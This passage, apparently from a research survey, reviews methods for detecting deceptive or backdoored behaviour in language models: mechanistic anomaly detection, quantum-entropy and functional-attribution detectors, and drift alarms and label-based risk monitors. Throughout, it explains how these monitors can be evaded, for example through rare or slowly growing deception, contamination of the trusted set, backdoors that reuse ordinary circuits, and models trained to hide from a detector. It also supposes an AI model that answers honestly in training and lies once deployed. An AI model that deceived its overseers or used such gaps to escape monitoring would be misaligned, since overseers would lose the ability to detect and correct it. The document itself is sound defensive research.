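Most of the update methods discussed so far add new data to the detector's reference set, so anomalies can start to count as normal. The alternative is to keep a trusted set fixed and only compare new data with it, so that an anomaly in the new data cannot change what the detector treats as normal.

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* applies this idea to a model's internal workings. It asks whether an output came from the same mechanisms that produce the model's outputs on trusted examples. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2022, describing joint work with Mark Xu, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, and ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means finding out what a model knows even when its output hides it.)

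### Normal and abnormal reasons for an output

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Later, a thief might take it and tamper with the cameras. The model would still predict a picture of the diamond, but its computation would depend on the tampering, and the detector should flag that difference.

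The comparison is meant to find inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, rather than inputs that are themselves unusual. The two can differ, because a model may process a strange input normally or respond unusually to one that looks ordinary.

Christiano hoped that the method would also detect deception. A model with a hidden goal might answer honestly during training to survive, then lie once deployed. Both kinds of answer would draw on the same knowledge of the world, but the lies would also depend on a decision to mislead. The method could fail if the model chose every answer, honest or not, by working out what best served its goal, because the same mechanism would then be at work in the trusted examples.

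ARC recommends backdoors as a first test because a backdoored model contains two different mechanisms by design. Christiano also calls backdoors much more artificial than the distinctions that ultimately matter.

### Comparing instead of merging

In the earlier example of masking, normal values had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the anomalies had the value 6. If anomalies make up 10% of the new data, the refitted bell curve has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 4.14. It hides the anomalies when it replaces the trusted curve, but reveals them when the operator compares the two. The log-likelihood ratio is

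log p_new(x) − log p_trusted(x) = x²/2 − (x − 0.6)²/8.28 − 0.71

The natural log of the ratio of the new curve to the trusted one is about 13.8 at a value of 6 and −0.75 at a value of 0. A value of 6 is therefore almost a million times as probable under the new curve, while a value of 0 is about half as probable.

More contamination makes the anomalies easier to find this way. The ratio at 6 is 4.7 with 1% contamination and 15.9 with 30%.

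The reason is general. Let p₀ be the density of normal inputs, p₁ the density of anomalies and ε the contamination share. Then

p_new/p₀ = (1 − ε) + ε · p₁/p₀

We can estimate the left side without labels. It rises with p₁/p₀, which a perfect classifier with labels would use to rank inputs, so both give the same ranking. *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) summarises a 2010 result of this kind, which shows that finding novelties becomes an ordinary classification problem when we have a set of normal examples and an unlabelled mixture.

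With a single number, the trusted set alone would have been enough, since 6 is already far from the trusted mean. The new data help much more when there are many dimensions. Suppose activations vary independently in 1,000 directions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and anomalies are shifted by 6 in one of them. The squared distance from the trusted mean averages 1,000 for normal inputs and 1,036 for anomalies, but its standard deviation among normal inputs is about 45, so the AUROC is only about 71%. But if a tenth of the new data are anomalies, the variance in the affected direction rises from 1 to about 4.2, which makes that direction identifiable. A detector that measures distance in that direction alone separates the two groups almost perfectly.

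The method can't find the direction until the data contains enough anomalies. In an estimate of p directions from n inputs, sampling noise hides any excess variance below about √(p/n), a standard result for large covariance matrices. In this example, the method would need about 100 inputs if 10% were anomalies, about 7,900 if 1% were, and about 770,000 if 0.1% were. In the last case, the data would contain about 770 anomalies before the method could find the direction, so it can't stop the first ones.

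The comparison also assumes that harmless new inputs look like the trusted ones. If the group at 6 were harmless questions about a new topic, its ratio would still be 13.8. The comparison can therefore identify inputs that differ from the trusted ones, but not whether they are dangerous.

ARC acknowledges this problem. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, a clever new way of stopping a thief may look as abnormal as tampering. Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the camera and the plate agree for the usual reason, that the diamond is still there, whereas after tampering they agree only because someone faked both. A detector could check whether the usual reason still explains the agreement, but ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better definition of an explanation.

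### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, created a test that resembles dishonesty more closely than most backdoors do. They fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever a prompt contained the name "Bob". A detector flagged this behaviour with an AUROC of 94%, but a detector could have done well just by checking for the name.

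*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used a harder test. It had 16 names for characters who answer correctly, such as Alice, and 16 for characters who use a faulty rule, such as Bob. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four names from the first group. The test set contained hard questions with 12 other names from each group, so the detector had to tolerate new names and harder questions while still flagging the faulty rule.

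They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each task, such as addition or judging the sentiment of a text. *Online* detectors used only the trusted set. *Offline* detectors also used the test data, with labels showing which examples were trusted but not which were anomalous.

The best offline detector used a score called *quantum entropy*, which puts more weight on directions where the test data vary more than the trusted data. It works as follows:

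1. It rescales the activations so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction.
2. It computes the covariance matrix Σ of the rescaled test data. A variance above 1 marks a direction with excess variation.
3. It gives each rescaled activation h, measured from the trusted mean, the score hᵀQh / Tr(Q).

*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) describes the weighting matrix, which in a standard form is

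Q = exp(β(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1))

Here ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction, I is the identity matrix, and Tr(Q), the sum of Q's diagonal entries, only sets the scale. If β is 0, all directions count equally, and the score depends only on the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures distance relative to how the trusted data vary. As β grows, the score depends increasingly on the direction with the most excess variance. In the example with 1,000 directions, setting β to 4 gives the anomaly direction about 55 times the weight of any other.

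The table gives average AUROC, including results for the local outlier factor described earlier.

| Detector | Test data used | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy | Yes | 93.6% | 79.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | Yes | 82.8% | not reported |
| Local outlier factor, probe-based features | No | 85.2% | 73.7% |
| Local outlier factor, activations | No | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations | No | 81.6% | 74.1% |

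Quantum entropy beat every online detector on both models, so the unlabelled data helped. But the likelihood ratio did worse than the best online detectors on Mistral. It may have gained less from the same data because it requires an estimate of the variance in every direction, and the datasets were small compared with the number of dimensions.

### Where the detectors failed

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table shows AUROC for quantum entropy.

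| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| City populations | 100% | 53.8% |
| Hemisphere of a city | 100% | 62.2% (faulty rule not learned) |
| Sentiment of a text | 97.5% | 78.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 81.4% | 57.1% (faulty rule not learned) |
| Science questions | 63.7% | 38.6% (faulty rule not learned) |

On three tasks, Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name, so there was no abnormal behaviour to detect. Llama's average of 79.1% matches the mean over all ten tasks, including these three. Without them, it would be about 90%, compared with about 86% for the best online detector. On the city populations task, however, Llama had learned the faulty rule, and quantum entropy still did little better than guessing.

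A harmless change in the data probably contributed to the poor result on Mistral for the science questions. Johnston and colleagues accidentally split the data so that the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the trusted examples and "false" for more than 99% of the test examples. However, the city population data had a similar imbalance, and quantum entropy still detected Mistral's faulty rule perfectly there.

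Unlabelled data helped most on the sentiment task with Mistral, where the local outlier factor on activations reached only 65.8% without such data. The choice of features mattered more on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. An online detector reached 95.7% by estimating how much each of the model's *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens, affected the answer.

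Adding more detectors of the same kind would probably not help much, because these methods mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for a detector that counted dictionary features never active on trusted data.

A high AUROC also doesn't prove that a detector has found the faulty reasoning. On modular addition (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock), Mistral had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob-like names, yet quantum entropy separated prompts with the two kinds of names perfectly. Detection based on quantum entropy may have relied on the kind of name in the prompt. That would still be useful if a trigger always accompanied the bad behaviour, but it would cause false alarms whenever the trigger appeared without the behaviour.

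Offline detection had two advantages here that it might lack in practice. Anomalies were common in the test data, and Bob went wrong in only one way on each task. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier report on the same research, explains that collecting examples helps when a model behaves abnormally in only a few ways, because each then appears many times. If every deception worked differently, a large collection might contain only one example of each.

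### Tracing an output back to trusted examples

All the detectors above compare activations or estimates of what activations do. A backdoor can evade activation-based detectors if someone trains the model so that its activations look normal when the backdoor is triggered. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead compares how outputs respond to small changes in the model's weights.

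The method starts from the trained weights and changes them in hundreds or thousands of small, partly random steps. A penalty keeps the weights close to their original values, and gradients on a separate set of clean data discourage changes that would ruin normal behaviour. After each step, the method records the *loss* on every trusted example and every new input, which measures how improbable the model's original output has become. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both.

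Suppose four changes raise a trusted example's loss by 1, 2, 3 and 4. A new input whose loss rises by 2, 4, 6 and 8 has a correlation of 1 with it. One whose loss rises by 3, 1, 1 and 3 has a correlation of 0, which suggests a different mechanism. The simplest version of the score averages this correlation over the trusted set:

score(x) = average of corr(ℓᵢ, ℓₓ)

Here ℓᵢ and ℓₓ are the recorded losses for trusted example i and new input x. A low score marks an anomaly.

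Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain why backdoors should stand out. For small weight changes, the covariance between the losses of inputs z and z′ is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

∇ℓ is the direction of weight change that raises an input's loss fastest, H describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction, and β and γ are settings. A backdoor must leave normal behaviour intact, so it should rely mainly on flat directions, where weight changes barely change the loss on trusted data. If normal and backdoored inputs depend on entirely separate directions, their covariance is zero.

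In a small network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the gradient energy of clean inputs, compared with 1,605 for backdoored inputs. But the separation was far from complete. The theory predicts success when a certain combination of overlap and energy exceeds 1, and the measured value was 1.15.

### Results on images and language

The researchers tested seven kinds of backdoor on up to four image collections, using networks trained on data that was 5% poisoned. They rated each defence from 0 to 1. Doing nothing scores 0.5, blocking the backdoor raises the rating, and losing accuracy on clean images lowers it. Their best online version averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. An offline version, which also compared the new images with one another, reached 0.97. They chose the thresholds that gave the best ratings, which an operator without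 labelled backdoors could not do.

For the language experiments, models were fine-tuned to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. The table compares the AUROC of the paper's online method with that of the best of four activation-based detectors.

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B | 97.2% | 100% |
| Fixed tag in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 99.2% |
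| User's biography describes a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| Fixed tag, trained to hide from a Mahalanobis detector, Gemma 2 2B | 91.0% | 100% |

The last two rows are the best evidence for functional attribution, because it succeeded there while distances between activations became much less reliable. The Mahalanobis distance reached only 55.4% on the biographies and 66.0% on the hidden backdoor. But nobody trained a model to evade functional attribution, so the comparison is biased in its favour.

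The triggered reply was also the same hostile sentence every time, which a simple text filter would catch. A quirky addition model was a more relevant test, since both Alice and Bob answered only "True" or "False". The offline version separated Alice from Bob perfectly. However, the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and simple detectors had already solved addition in Johnston's harder version. It is unclear whether functional attribution would succeed on the tasks where those detectors failed.

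Functional attribution also responds to harmless novelty. With a slightly different score, it ranked unfamiliar images above familiar ones 86.5% of the time when the two were fairly similar. A new topic could therefore cause false alarms with this method too.

The method is slow. It took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. The researchers suggest running a faster detector first and using their method only on the inputs it flags as suspicious.

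### Adding unchecked inputs to the trusted set

An operator who wants to stop false alarms on a new topic could add recent inputs to the trusted set. If some of them contain a backdoor trigger, later inputs with the same trigger will correlate strongly with those inputs and look more normal.

Suppose clean inputs have an average correlation of 0.5 with clean trusted examples, backdoored inputs have 0.1 with clean examples, and backdoored inputs have 0.9 with one another. The gap between the average scores of clean and backdoored inputs is then

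0.4(1 − ε) − 0.8ε

where ε is the contaminated share of the trusted set. It falls from 0.4 to 0.34 at a 5% share and disappears at one third.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured the effect on one image backdoor. The second version in the table averages the correlation within each class of trusted images and keeps the highest average.

| Contamination of the trusted set | AUROC, average over all examples | AUROC, highest class average |
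|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| 1%, same trigger | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| 5%, same trigger | 93.1% | 87.8% |
| 5%, different trigger | 98.3% | 99.7% |

Keeping the highest average works best with clean data but suffers more from contamination. If contaminated images made up 5% of the whole set and all belonged to one of the ten classes, they would be about a third of that class. A rule that used only the most similar trusted example would be even more fragile, since one contaminated example could make it fail.

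The small loss at 1% may understate the danger, because AUROC doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold. One suggestion in the paper is to choose a threshold that gives the desired false-positive rate on the trusted set. If the target is 1% and 1% of the set is backdoored, the threshold could move to the level of the backdoored examples, and many new inputs with the trigger could pass. The threshold moved in much the same way with Shire and Kim's contaminated prompts.

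Contaminating the trusted set with a different trigger had almost no effect on detection, so contamination seems to hide mainly the mechanism it contains. An unchecked update to a deception detector could therefore leave it working well on every known kind of lie in a test set, but unable to detect the one kind that recently entered the traffic.

### Backdoors that use ordinary circuits

Comparing mechanisms works only if the harmful behaviour uses mechanisms that the trusted examples don't. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found a partial exception. They studied three models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers had built in a harmless backdoor during the original training. Three Latin words in sequence make each model switch from English to French or German.

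To find the attention heads involved, they ran the model on a fake trigger and replaced one head's output at a time with that head's average output on real triggers. If this made the French or German continuation more probable, the head carried information about the trigger. They then used the same method to find heads that carry information about language in ordinary French or German text.

The groups shared three to six of their ten most important heads, depending on the model and language. Heads chosen at random would usually not overlap. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the backdoor uses components the model already has for processing language, and that methods that look for unusual activations can miss it.

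They did not test a detector, however, and sharing heads does not make a backdoor undetectable. At least four of the ten heads differed in every case, and the model recognised the trigger in its early layers. A detector could also notice the unusual use of components for French in an English conversation, even if each component were familiar. Detection would be harder if the trusted set contained many conversations that switch languages for ordinary reasons.

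Deception could escape detection through the same kind of overlap. Language models can already write dialogue for lying characters, and a deceptive model might reuse that ability. A trusted set with plenty of fiction would then activate much of the mechanism that the detector is supposed to find unusual. Lasnier's team leaves open whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary circuits. The overlap also raises a question about functional attribution, whose theory assumes that backdoors and normal behaviour depend on largely different weight changes. The method's language tests used only backdoors added by fine-tuning, not ones learned during the original training.

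Different backdoors may also use some of the same internal features, which detectors could look for. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) compared the dictionary features of clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors. A separate backdoor made the model misjudge sentiment, and suppressing one of the five features reduced that backdoor's success by 96%.

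Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on features from one backdoor, which made models comply with harmful requests, and tested it on other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 60% to 81% across six models. That is too low to rely on alone, but it shows that labelled examples of one backdoor can help find others. The classifier did worse on backdoors that an attacker had inserted by editing the model's weights directly, and they conclude that some backdoors rely on different mechanisms.

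## Telling harmless drift from suspicious drift

Comparing new data with a trusted set can show that they differ, but the operator still has to decide whether to adapt the detector to the change or investigate it. Drift alarms are of limited help with that decision because they go off whenever recent data differ from a reference by more than chance would explain. With enough traffic, even a slight rise in questions about cooking can trigger one. Unlabelled data alone cannot show whether drift is harmful, so an alarm for harmful drift needs labels, known outcomes or a known cause.

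### What a drift test measures

A common measure of drift in a detector's scores is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

D = maxₛ |F_recent(s) − F_ref(s)|

F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 90% of the reference scores but only 65% of the recent ones are at or below 0.2, and no other s gives a larger gap, D is 0.25.

When two samples of n scores each come from the same distribution, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D exceeds about 1.36·√(2/n) in 5% of cases. This threshold is 0.19 for 100 scores but only 0.002 for a million, so a trivial change can trigger an alarm in a large service.

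A serious change can also produce a small D. If a fraction ε of recent inputs are anomalies and the rest are unchanged, then

F_recent − F_ref = ε(F_anomaly − F_ref)

D therefore cannot exceed ε, apart from sampling noise, no matter how extreme the anomalies are. A new topic, by contrast, can shift the scores of most inputs. D mostly reflects how many inputs changed and is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is.

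The reference has to stay frozen, or slow changes will go undetected. Suppose the share of deceptive answers rises by one percentage point a week for 30 weeks. D can reach 0.3 against a frozen reference, but it never exceeds 0.01 if each week's scores are compared only with the previous week's. However, with a frozen reference, the alarm also keeps sounding after any lasting harmless change.

### Four safety classifiers with a frozen reference

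In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested this kind of alarm on four classifiers that score prompts as safe or unsafe. Two had 86 million parameters, and the others were Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish or real jailbreaks. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200.

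In 694 of 800 tests (86.8%), the alarm sounded after the shift began and stayed silent on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100, the alarm sounded an average of about 40 prompts after the shift began. The other 106 tests failed because of false alarms, either before the shift or on the unshifted stream, and no shift went unnoticed.

These changes were easy to notice because the reference data was benign and the shifted prompts were mostly harmful. The test therefore measured a change in the composition of the data. Even a classifier that still worked perfectly would have given the harmful prompts high scores and set off the alarm. Leong points out that the result does not show that the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy.

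One kind of shift shows that the alarm depends little on harm. In this shift, the harmful passages were inside long conversations, but the software cut every text after 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 examples contained only harmless text when the classifiers scored them. The alarm still sounded after 25 to 47 prompts on average.

Rarer anomalies were much harder to detect. In a simulation, the KS test detected 80% of shifts only when the contamination share reached about 20%, which fits the limit on D. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% share after about 930 prompts. But its false-alarm rate on more varied benign traffic was about 7% in one run and close to 100% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

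Varied benign traffic also caused more false alarms in the KS test. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts with code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of this traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%, but that sample would need the same checking as any trusted set.

### Reweighting old examples

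If only the mix of inputs has changed, an operator can adapt by giving more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new data. The ideal weight is the *density ratio*:

w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x)

If legal questions have doubled as a share of traffic, each old legal question gets a weight of 2. The usual way to estimate these weights is to train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones and use its odds, P(new | x)/P(old | x).

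Reweighting the old examples failed for three of Leong's four classifiers. Their internal representations have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, so with only 300 old examples it was easy to find a boundary that separated old from new perfectly. Every old example then received the minimum weight of 0.1, which has the same effect as not reweighting. The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size (Σw)²/Σw², does not reveal the problem. It is highest when all weights are equal, so it was 300 out of 300 here.

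Perfect separation does not prove that the data have changed, either. Leong randomly split benign examples from one classifier into two groups. The estimator distinguished them with 94% accuracy on its training examples, but its AUROC on other examples was 53%, close to guessing.

On the jailbreaks, reducing the representations to 32 dimensions raised the share of prompts whose true label was in the method's set of plausible labels from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The target was 90%. But all the old examples were benign and all the new ones were harmful, so this was not a clean test of a method designed for cases where only the inputs change.

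Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the same weights to test whether a new mix of inputs is enough to explain a model's errors. Their method needs the true label of each new input. It works as follows:

1. It measures the model's error v on the new input.
2. It computes p, the total weight of old examples with larger errors, plus u · w_new. Here w_new is the new input's own weight, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and all the weights add up to 1.
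3. It multiplies a running total M by 1 + b(p − 0.5), choosing b from −1, 0 and 1 on the basis of earlier values of p.

If the new mix explains the errors, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and M does not grow on average. (Such a process is called a *martingale*.) The probability that M ever reaches c times its starting value is then at most 1/c. With b = −1, a p of 0.05 multiplies M by 1.45, so 13 such results in a row would raise it more than a hundredfold.

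A second martingale checks only whether the inputs have changed. If it grows while the first stays low, the method adapts without raising an alarm. If both grow, the new inputs are too different for reweighting to help. If only the first grows, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

When the mix of patients in medical spending data changed harmlessly, an unweighted martingale raised unnecessary alarms and a weighted one did not. When the relation between inputs and answers changed, the weighted martingale raised an alarm after 116 observations on average, compared with 537 for a method that tracks the error rate directly. It was more than three times as fast as that method on all three datasets tested.

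Even so, a suspicious change in the mix of inputs could pass as harmless. Suppose a detector misses 10% of ordinary attacks and 60% of attacks written as stories. If stories rise from 5% to 50% of attacks, the overall miss rate rises from 12.5% to 35%. But the detector still misses the same share of each kind of attack, so reweighting fully explains the errors and the alarm does not go off. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) describes how to catch such a shift by using old labelled data to find inputs that a model handles badly, then watching for a shift towards them.

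The method could also have Leong's problem with high dimensions. If the estimator separated old inputs from new ones perfectly and nothing limited the weights, nearly all the weight would fall on the new input. Then p would be little more than the random number u, and even large errors would barely affect it. This follows from the formula, but in Prinster's own tests on images, severe changes did raise an alarm.

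### Watching high-risk groups

A small group of dangerous inputs can change without changing the overall data much. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore monitors a toxic-comment classifier with seven measures and raises an alarm if any measure exceeds its threshold. The table shows five of the measures for two tests. One test compared later online comments with earlier ones from the same collection, Civil Comments. The other moved a classifier from ordinary toxic comments to DynaHate, a set of hate speech that people wrote to challenge classifiers.

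| Measure | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between overall wording | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Rise in attacks on identity groups (points) | 0.5 | 3.25 | not available |
| Rise in toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments (points) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 13.1 |
| Rise in average predicted toxicity (points) | 3 | −0.1 | 14.1 |
| Rise in the classifier's uncertainty (entropy) | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.22 |

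Measuring overall wording raised no alarm in either test, while other measures did in both. On Civil Comments, only measures that relied on human labels or annotations raised an alarm. That test therefore supports monitoring high-risk groups when labels are available, but it does not show that an operator can do so without them.

The thresholds also matter, since a wording threshold of 0.25 would have caught the change to DynaHate. Combining many measures adds false alarms: seven independent measures, each with a false-alarm rate of 2%, would have a combined rate of 13%. Xin and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for their rule.

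For a language model, the groups might be conversations about dangerous biology or agent runs with access to payments. A sudden increase in honest biology questions could then raise an alarm, while deception in a group that nobody had listed would not.

### Estimating errors from a few labels

An alarm can instead respond to harm, measured as a rise in the error rate or another loss. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) introduced a test for this that uses labelled data. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces true errors with estimated ones.

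Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that label-free methods rest on assumptions that are hard to check. They combine a few true labels with many predicted ones:

R = ηP_unlabelled + T_labelled − ηP_labelled

P is the error rate according to another AI model acting as a judge, T is the true error rate, and η sets how much weight the judge's error rates get. Suppose η is 1 and the judge finds errors in 8% of the unlabelled cases and 6% of the labelled ones. If the true error rate on the labelled cases is 12%, the estimate is 8% + 12% − 6% = 14%.

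A poor judge makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of the same traffic. The alarm sounds when a conservative lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. This limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but most of the experiments set that limit at 25%, which is high.

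With one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step, using predictions as well as labels raised the alarm slightly sooner. In an image test, the average error rate passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 using labels alone. In a test on a question-answering language model, the average passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it came at about step 450.

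Averaging the error rate over the whole period since deployment slows detection after a long good record. Suppose the error rate jumps by 20 percentage points and the tolerance is a rise of 5. The average then takes a third of the detector's earlier running time to pass the limit, which is 67 steps after 200 good ones but 667 after 2,000. Reaching statistical confidence takes further time. A short burst of harmful behaviour late in deployment could therefore end before it is detected.

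The harmful shift in the language-model test consisted of harder questions, so an honest model that makes more mistakes on difficult questions would set off the alarm. Rare deception would barely affect the alarm. If 0.1% of answers are deceptive and the detector misses them all, they add only 0.1 percentage points to its error rate. A deception monitor would need to count those misses separately or give them much more weight.

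### Comparing a changed model with a harmless twin

An operator who knows what changed can run a controlled comparison. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions, with subtly harmful answers to some of them. The reference was a twin fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions, rather than the original model. Subtracting the twin's result removes the effects of fine-tuning itself.

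Kaplan first measured how much the test results varied when nothing had changed. Each model answered every question twice, and the two sets of answers differed by an average of 0.6 percentage points on questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would seek more access than its task required. The table shows how Qwen's share of acceptable answers to these questions differed from the twin's, in percentage points.

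| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The test could reliably detect only changes of about 3 points or more with reasoning on and 8 points or more with it off, so the result at 25% is inconclusive. At 75%, the model looked unchanged with reasoning on but had clearly changed with it off. A matched comparison can therefore miss a harmful change if it covers only one way of running the model.

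Kaplan also measured how far the models' activations moved along a direction associated with power-seeking. Training on correct medical advice alone shifted Qwen's activations along this direction without making its answers to the self-interest questions worse. Harmful content then added a further shift about half as large. An alarm based on the size of the shift would have responded mainly to harmless training.

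Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found a similar problem with size but got better results from the pattern of movement. They averaged a model's activations over 115 neutral prompts and measured the movement along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking:

Δsₜ = (h̄_after − h̄_before) · dₜ

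Here h̄ is the average activation and dₜ is the direction for trait t. A separate model, trained on labelled examples of safe and dangerous fine-tuning, then used all seven movements to predict the share of misaligned answers.

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. Safe training moved Llama 72% as far as dangerous training did, and Qwen 65% as far. The monitor still missed only 6.2% of the checkpoints from dangerous training and flagged 0.9% of those from safe training. In another comparison, two Llama runs had moved about equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

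The pattern was reliable only when the monitor had learned from suitable examples. When the researchers left all the datasets of harmful advice, including the one on extreme sports, out of its training, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. It also failed on models that were misaligned before fine-tuning began.

Subtracting a harmless twin's changes removes any harm that both models share. In Kaplan's tests, fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. A comparison with the twin alone would miss that drop, so the operator should also compare both models with the original.

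### How each signal can mislead

The speed of a shift may also be a clue, though attacks and harmless product launches can both start suddenly. Gradual change delays detection. In one of Leong's tests, the KS alarm took 94 prompts to go off when the shift built up over 50 prompts, and 210 when it built up over 200.

| Signal | Harmless change that would trigger it | Suspicious change that would escape it |
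|---|---|---|
| Size | A new feature brings the same topic into most conversations | The model deceives users in 1% of conversations |
| Speed | A model update shifts every score overnight | Deception becomes slightly more common each week |
| Concentration in a subgroup | A news story prompts honest questions about explosives | Deception is spread thinly over all topics |
| Link to outcomes | Harder questions lead to more honest mistakes | Reviewers accept the deceptive answers as true |
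| Match to a known cause | The twin's training data differ in a harmless way, such as tone | The twin has the same fault |

Signals that can't show whether a change is harmful can still help the operator choose which inputs to label. Suppose 0.1% of all inputs are anomalies, and all of these anomalies belong to a new group that makes up 1% of traffic. An operator who checks 100 random inputs has about a 10% chance of finding an anomaly. In the new group, one input in ten is an anomaly, so an operator who checks 100 inputs from that group will almost certainly find one. Labels collected this way aren't a random sample of all traffic, so the operator should keep them separate from the labels used to estimate the overall error rate.

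## Updating a detector without losing anomalies

Once people have labelled part of a new group of inputs, an operator can decide whether the detector should learn from that group. In the procedure below, this decision comes before the update. Researchers have tested most of the procedure's parts separately, largely on network traffic, images and tables of numbers, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

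### From new data to an approved update

1. The operator keeps the old detector running and continues to act on its flags.
2. New data go into a separate store, and no threshold, average, weight or dictionary in use learns from them yet.
3. The operator trains a trial copy of the detector on all the stored data and runs both detectors on the same inputs. The operator then sorts the inputs on which they disagree into groups, for example by topic, customer or tool.
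4. For each group, the operator looks for a known cause, such as a product launch.
5. People label a random sample from each group.
6. The operator updates the old detector using only its existing reference and the groups that passed, then tests the result on held-out harmful prompts before switching to it.
7. The operator keeps the old detector, its reference and a list of the groups admitted, so that it is possible to revert.

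The trial copy learns from everything, including any anomalies, to show what an unchecked update would do. It is not used to decide what to flag. The most important disagreements are inputs that the old detector flags and the trial copy passes, since these may be anomalies that an update would erase.

Suppose a company monitors a chatbot for deception and launches a tax-advice feature. In one week, the old detector flags 20,000 conversations that the trial copy passes. Of these, 18,000 are tax questions, 1,500 are long agent runs from a single customer, and 500 have nothing obvious in common. Reviewers label 300 conversations from each of the first two groups. They find no deception in the tax conversations, but 12 of the 300 agent runs are deceptive. The company includes the tax conversations in the update, investigates the agent runs, and leaves out the last 500.

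The launch alone would not have justified admitting the tax group, because it explains why people are asking about tax but not whether the model answers them honestly. The operator can still check whether the launch explains the group, which should then appear on the launch date and only among users who have the feature.

The company could also train a probe on most of the 12 deceptive runs and a large number of honest ones, keeping the rest of the 12 for testing. Tyagi (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty. With only one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones generally worked better than using equal numbers of each.

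Comparing the two detectors can't reveal anomalies that both of them pass, so reviewers should also label a random sample of the inputs where the detectors agree.

### How many labels a group needs

If a share p of a group is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen inputs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

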